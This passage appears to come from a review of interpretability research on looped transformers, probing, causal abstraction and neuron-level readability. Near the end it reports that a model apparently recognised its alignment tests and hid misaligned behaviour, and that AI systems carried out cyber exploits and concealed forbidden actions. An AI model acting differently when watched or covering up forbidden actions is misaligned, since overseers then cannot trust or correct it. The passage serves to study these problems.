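Depth-recurrent language models are looped transformers, so they take their extra steps before producing each token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) followed the activations of four such models through up to 128 loops, mostly on school mathematics problems. In three of them (Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops), the activations after each layer soon stopped changing from one loop to the next. The layers still did different things, so the activations repeated the same cycle in every loop. In the fourth model, Ouro, the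 activations kept drifting.

Within each loop, most of the models went through the same kinds of stages as an ordinary transformer, mixing information between tokens in some layers and refining the prediction in later ones. Each loop therefore looks more like another complete attempt at the problem than the next instruction in a program. Once the activations repeat, further loops cannot add a step, so any distinct steps would have to occur in the early loops.

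*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for unwritten reasoning steps in Huginn by testing it on arithmetic, and reports limited evidence of intermediate results before the final answer. What the activations seemed to contain depended heavily on the layer and on the method used to read them. Extra loops improved accuracy only slightly, and Huginn remained much less accurate than models that write out their reasoning.

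Measuring how much a model depends on its loops is also difficult. The usual test stops the model early and records how much worse its predictions become. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) applied a more controlled evaluation to five model configurations and found that the usual test substantially overestimates how much the loops contribute. A model stopped early may do badly because its final layers receive activations unlike those in training, rather than because it missed a reasoning step.

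A loop in the architecture thus lets a model work step by step but does not reliably produce steps that researchers can identify. The clearest steps appear when training ties them to the loops. In the shuffling experiments, small models with as many loops as shuffles completed one shuffle per loop. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) added loops to an existing language model and trained it on the correct internal state at each one. In tests that spliced in a counterfactual state, the model behaved as if it were carrying a single program forward rather than holding many possible answers at once. However, its training had specified those steps, so the result does not show that a looped language model would learn them from predicting text alone.

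## What interpretability methods can and cannot establish

Most of what researchers know about the internals of trained models comes from probes and interventions. One way to judge these methods is to try them on a machine that engineers already understand.

### A neuroscientist's tools on a processor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a chip that runs a fetch-execute cycle. They recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors in a simulation of the chip as it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the recordings with methods neuroscientists use on brain data.

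"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed transistors one at a time from a simulated MOS 6502 chip and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. The transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, which a game may or may not need while it starts, so a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is not necessarily specific to that game.

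Correlations were also misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that the five they examined had no direct connection with brightness. Another method reduced the whole chip's activity to six components. Some of these matched the clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct, but they did not explain the fetch-execute cycle. The clock signal, for example, shows that the chip works in steps but not what selects the next step.

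Jonas and Kording could change any part of their simulated chip's state and repeat the run, as researchers can with a transformer's activations, but their experiments lacked a hypothesis about a particular variable. An engineer who suspected that certain transistors held the program counter could copy their state from another run and check whether the chip continued from the other address. Jonas and Kording accept that a proposed structure would be fairly easy to test, and that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Activation patching on carefully matched prompts tests a proposed structure while the model repeats a single operation. The criticism therefore applies mainly to studies that only read activations or only remove components.

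### Readable but unused information

The four-line multiplication program shows how a probe can mislead. At the start of the first round, register A holds 2 and cell 10 holds 0; at the start of the second, A holds 1 and cell 10 holds 5. A probe on cell 10 could therefore recover the value of A perfectly, even though the processor tests A, not cell 10, to determine whether to loop.

Resetting cell 10 from 5 to 0 after the first round would make the program answer 5 instead of 10. Starting with 1 in register A would also give 5, but because the program would run one round instead of two. An experimenter who looked only at the final answer could wrongly conclude that cell 10 controls the loop.

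The same problem arises in language models. In Dai and Fan's counting experiments, a count was readable at the last token, but changing it there had almost no effect.

### Several algorithms for one network

XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. One program can compute it as "x or y, but not both", and another as "x and not y, or y and not x". Both programs always give the same answer, but their intermediate results differ.

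Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list its possible explanations. They found 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each sub-network had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, both fitted, and 159 ways of locating them in the network passed every intervention test.

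The logical function we attribute to a neuron can depend on how we interpret its activations. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and its activation is their sum. The neuron computes "x or y" if we count every activation above 0 as "true", but "x and y" if we count only activations above 1.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks, which may reduce the number of interpretations, but they are also far larger. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to such models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

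Some of these disagreements matter more than others. Two explanations can place the same variable in different neurons but give the same order of steps. An explanation in which a model follows one branch, however, conflicts with one in which it computes both branches and selects a result.

### A mapping that can fit any algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when an algorithm explains a network. A researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each depending on earlier ones, and proposes a mapping from the network's activations to the variables' values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

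Researchers test this with pairs of inputs. They run the network on both, which gives activations h and h′ at a chosen layer. An invertible function φ converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable v. The researchers combine v's coordinates from the second run with all the other coordinates from the first, then convert the result back into activations:

h* = φ⁻¹(v's coordinates from φ(h′), all other coordinates from φ(h))

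The network then finishes its run from h*. In the algorithm, the researchers keep the first input but set v to the value it takes on the second input. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In ordinary activation patching, φ leaves the activations as they are. *Distributed alignment search*, a common method, learns a linear φ that can only rotate or reflect the activations.

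Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then under certain conditions every algorithm for the task fits the network perfectly, so a perfect fit can't show which algorithm the network implements. The network must solve the task and have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Every layer must also keep enough information to identify the input and still be able to lead to any output.

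Suppose a network multiplies 5 by 2 using a memorized table, and a researcher proposes that it counts down in a register. If the activations identify the input, a flexible mapping φ can calculate what the register would hold and give that number its own coordinate. When the researcher changes the coordinate from 2 to 1, φ⁻¹ can produce activations that make the later layers answer 5. This result matches the proposed countdown even though the counting takes place in φ rather than in the network.

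Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested the language model Pythia-410M on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Their candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. When φ was an eight-layer neural network, the algorithm fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training, when the weights were random and the model could not do the task. With a linear φ, the fit became close only as the model learned.

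In a different task, one algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy even with a non-linear mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the mapping was too small, but the result shows that a mapping researchers can train will not fit every algorithm.

### Ruling out false matches

The simplest remedy is to restrict φ, for example to a rotation. A rotation cannot carry out the algorithm's steps, so a good fit has to come mostly from the network. But a linear mapping can miss variables that a model stores non-linearly. In a three-layer network, Sutter and colleagues found that two variables seemed to fade by the last layer under linear mappings, while non-linear mappings fitted well at every layer. They know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. A useful control is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the algorithm fits that network just as well, the match is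 not evidence of what the trained network learned.

Researchers can also test predictions on new data, and these tests are more convincing when the data involve a different kind of situation. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples they had not used to fit φ, and even the random models passed. By contrast, Tang and colleagues used the removal tag they found in the box task to predict errors in three situations that existing tests did not cover, and the models made those errors.

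A third safeguard is to design experiments in which rival explanations predict different outcomes. In the cursor experiments, a count, a set and a position each led to a different panel. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a smaller, preliminary case. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-option questions perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a sentence before each question suggested that the user meant harm. The model might have started representing the wrong answer as true, or its attention heads might have stopped attending to the right one. The researchers found that features for harm, together with one refusal feature, reduced the heads' attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, as would be expected if this was the cause. The mechanism resembles a conditional choice, although it changes which option the heads attend to rather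 than which steps follow.

Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a successful intervention may mislead if it activates a pathway the model does not normally use. Defenders of the methods replied that an explanation is useful if it lets people predict and change the model's behaviour. That standard is fair for many purposes, but meeting it does not show whether a model has a place marker, because models with and without one could respond the same way to some interventions.

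### Tests on models with known programs

Tracr compiles known programs into transformers, so researchers can check whether a circuit-finding method identifies the right components. But these compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. To make the test more realistic, Rohan Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench in 2024, a set of small transformers they trained to follow known programs, with weights more like those of ordinary models.

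In March 2026, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, proposed a way to tell whether two models follow the same algorithm without knowing what it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their procedure approximates this definition in three steps:

1. Make variants of each model by changing or removing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. The variants should still follow the original algorithm.
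2. Compare the activations of a model with those of its own variant and those of the other model. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear transformation can convert each into the other.
3. Repeat this n times in both directions, and count how often the model is closer to its own variant. If s is that count, the score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models follow the same algorithm, a model should be closer to its own variant in about half of the 2n comparisons, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0.

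Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count. Using a technique from Gupta's group, they made 100 transformers for each program, all at least 96% accurate. Models that followed the same program had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 between models that followed different sorting programs, and 0.01 between sorting and counting models. The scoring method can therefore detect broad similarities as well as exact matches.

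It also worked on pretrained models. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits to name the recipient in a sentence. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. If a small model follows the same algorithm as a large one, researchers could study the small one instead.

The procedure requires knowing which components do not matter, and for GPT-2 and Pythia this information came from the earlier circuit studies. RASP has no jumps, so the six programs do not show whether the score would detect a program counter. Giannou and colleagues' SUBLEQ machine would be a better test. Similar activations could also come from different algorithms, because a step-by-step update and a parallel shortcut may both produce the correct state at every token.

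### Whether distributed computation is unreadable

To test any of these hypotheses, researchers have to find the relevant variables in the activations. Many have doubted that individual neurons would reveal them because of *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for unrelated concepts. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the activations into cleaner features, which meant they were studying an approximation of the network.

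In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent tangle in an early image model to its architecture and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

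Cammarata's colleagues then studied a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert MLPs on every forward pass raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role or one dominant role. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions were also good enough to simulate a neuron's strong activations. Replacing a removed neuron's activations with the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

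*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron would look unrelated in a list, but its output is the same in both cases. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

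Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A computation can thus be distributed across many parts and still be readable. In their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

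Model size is another difficulty, because larger models can use more neurons per token even when they use a smaller share of them. Goodfire measured sparsity in one model, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), extended the test to 23 models. For the same 2.9% rise in loss, the share of neurons a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. According to the reply, Goodfire's count also omitted a part of each layer that is always active, and including it raises the share of active neurons that Goodfire's rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

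Readable neurons would make a control variable easier to find, but listing their roles would not explain control. Jonas and Kording knew what every transistor did, but their analyses did not recover the fetch-execute cycle. The studies also describe MLP neurons, while much of the evidence about how the next step is selected concerns attention heads. In the image-listing model, the choice of the next item was spread over so many heads that researchers could not isolate it.

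### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Before most of these neuron results appeared, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, says that progress had been disappointing and lists several obstacles. Superposition made networks hard to divide into parts, and sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers remove a component, others can compensate for it, so an important component may seem to do nothing. More and more behaviour also depends on long chains of thought, tool use and repeated exchanges with users, which a study of a single forward pass does not cover.

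The Google DeepMind team also argues that partial understanding is often enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognized the tests. Without a full account of the model, researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The Google DeepMind team still describes reverse engineering as one bet among several, but wants researchers to judge it by whether it leads to successful predictions or solves practical problems.

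Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating such incidents requires knowing what a model was representing when it acted and what led to its decision.

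Neither announcement is evidence that models lack control structures. The neuron studies weaken one of Google DeepMind's reasons, superposition, but self-repair and long interactions remain problems. The change may also suit the search for control structures, since an investigator asking why a model took a particular action needs to identify a variable that affected it, not decompile the whole model.

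### The evidence needed for a control structure

To show that a model has a program counter, researchers would have to find a variable, change it and correctly predict which step runs next. Suppose a model has learned to run the multiplication program internally. It has completed line 0 once, so A is 2, cell 10 is 5 and the next line is 1. If researchers overwrite only the program counter, they should see the following results.

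| Place marker set to | Lines the model should carry out | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 10 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |

Setting the marker to 0 gives the same answer as setting it to 2, so the researchers also have to check the intermediate values. After the first altered step, cell 10 should contain 10 in one case and still contain 5 in the other.

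To find the marker, researchers would compare runs that are at different lines but have the same numbers, matching token positions and visible text as closely as possible. Otherwise they might find a code for the data or the length of the text. They should fix their mapping before making the predictions, and check that the same search fails on an untrained network.

The marker should also work when copied from one run to another. Researchers could take it from a run that is multiplying 7 by 3 and has just reached line 0, and insert it into the run on 5 and 2. The model should then add another 5 and finish with 15. If it adds 7 instead, the copied activations contain data as well as the position in the program.

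To test for branching, researchers would change the value the program checks and leave the marker unchanged. If they set A to 0 just before line 2, the model should halt with 5 in cell 10. It may still compute another addition, since some hand-built transformers prepare every line in parallel, but that addition should not change the total or any later step.
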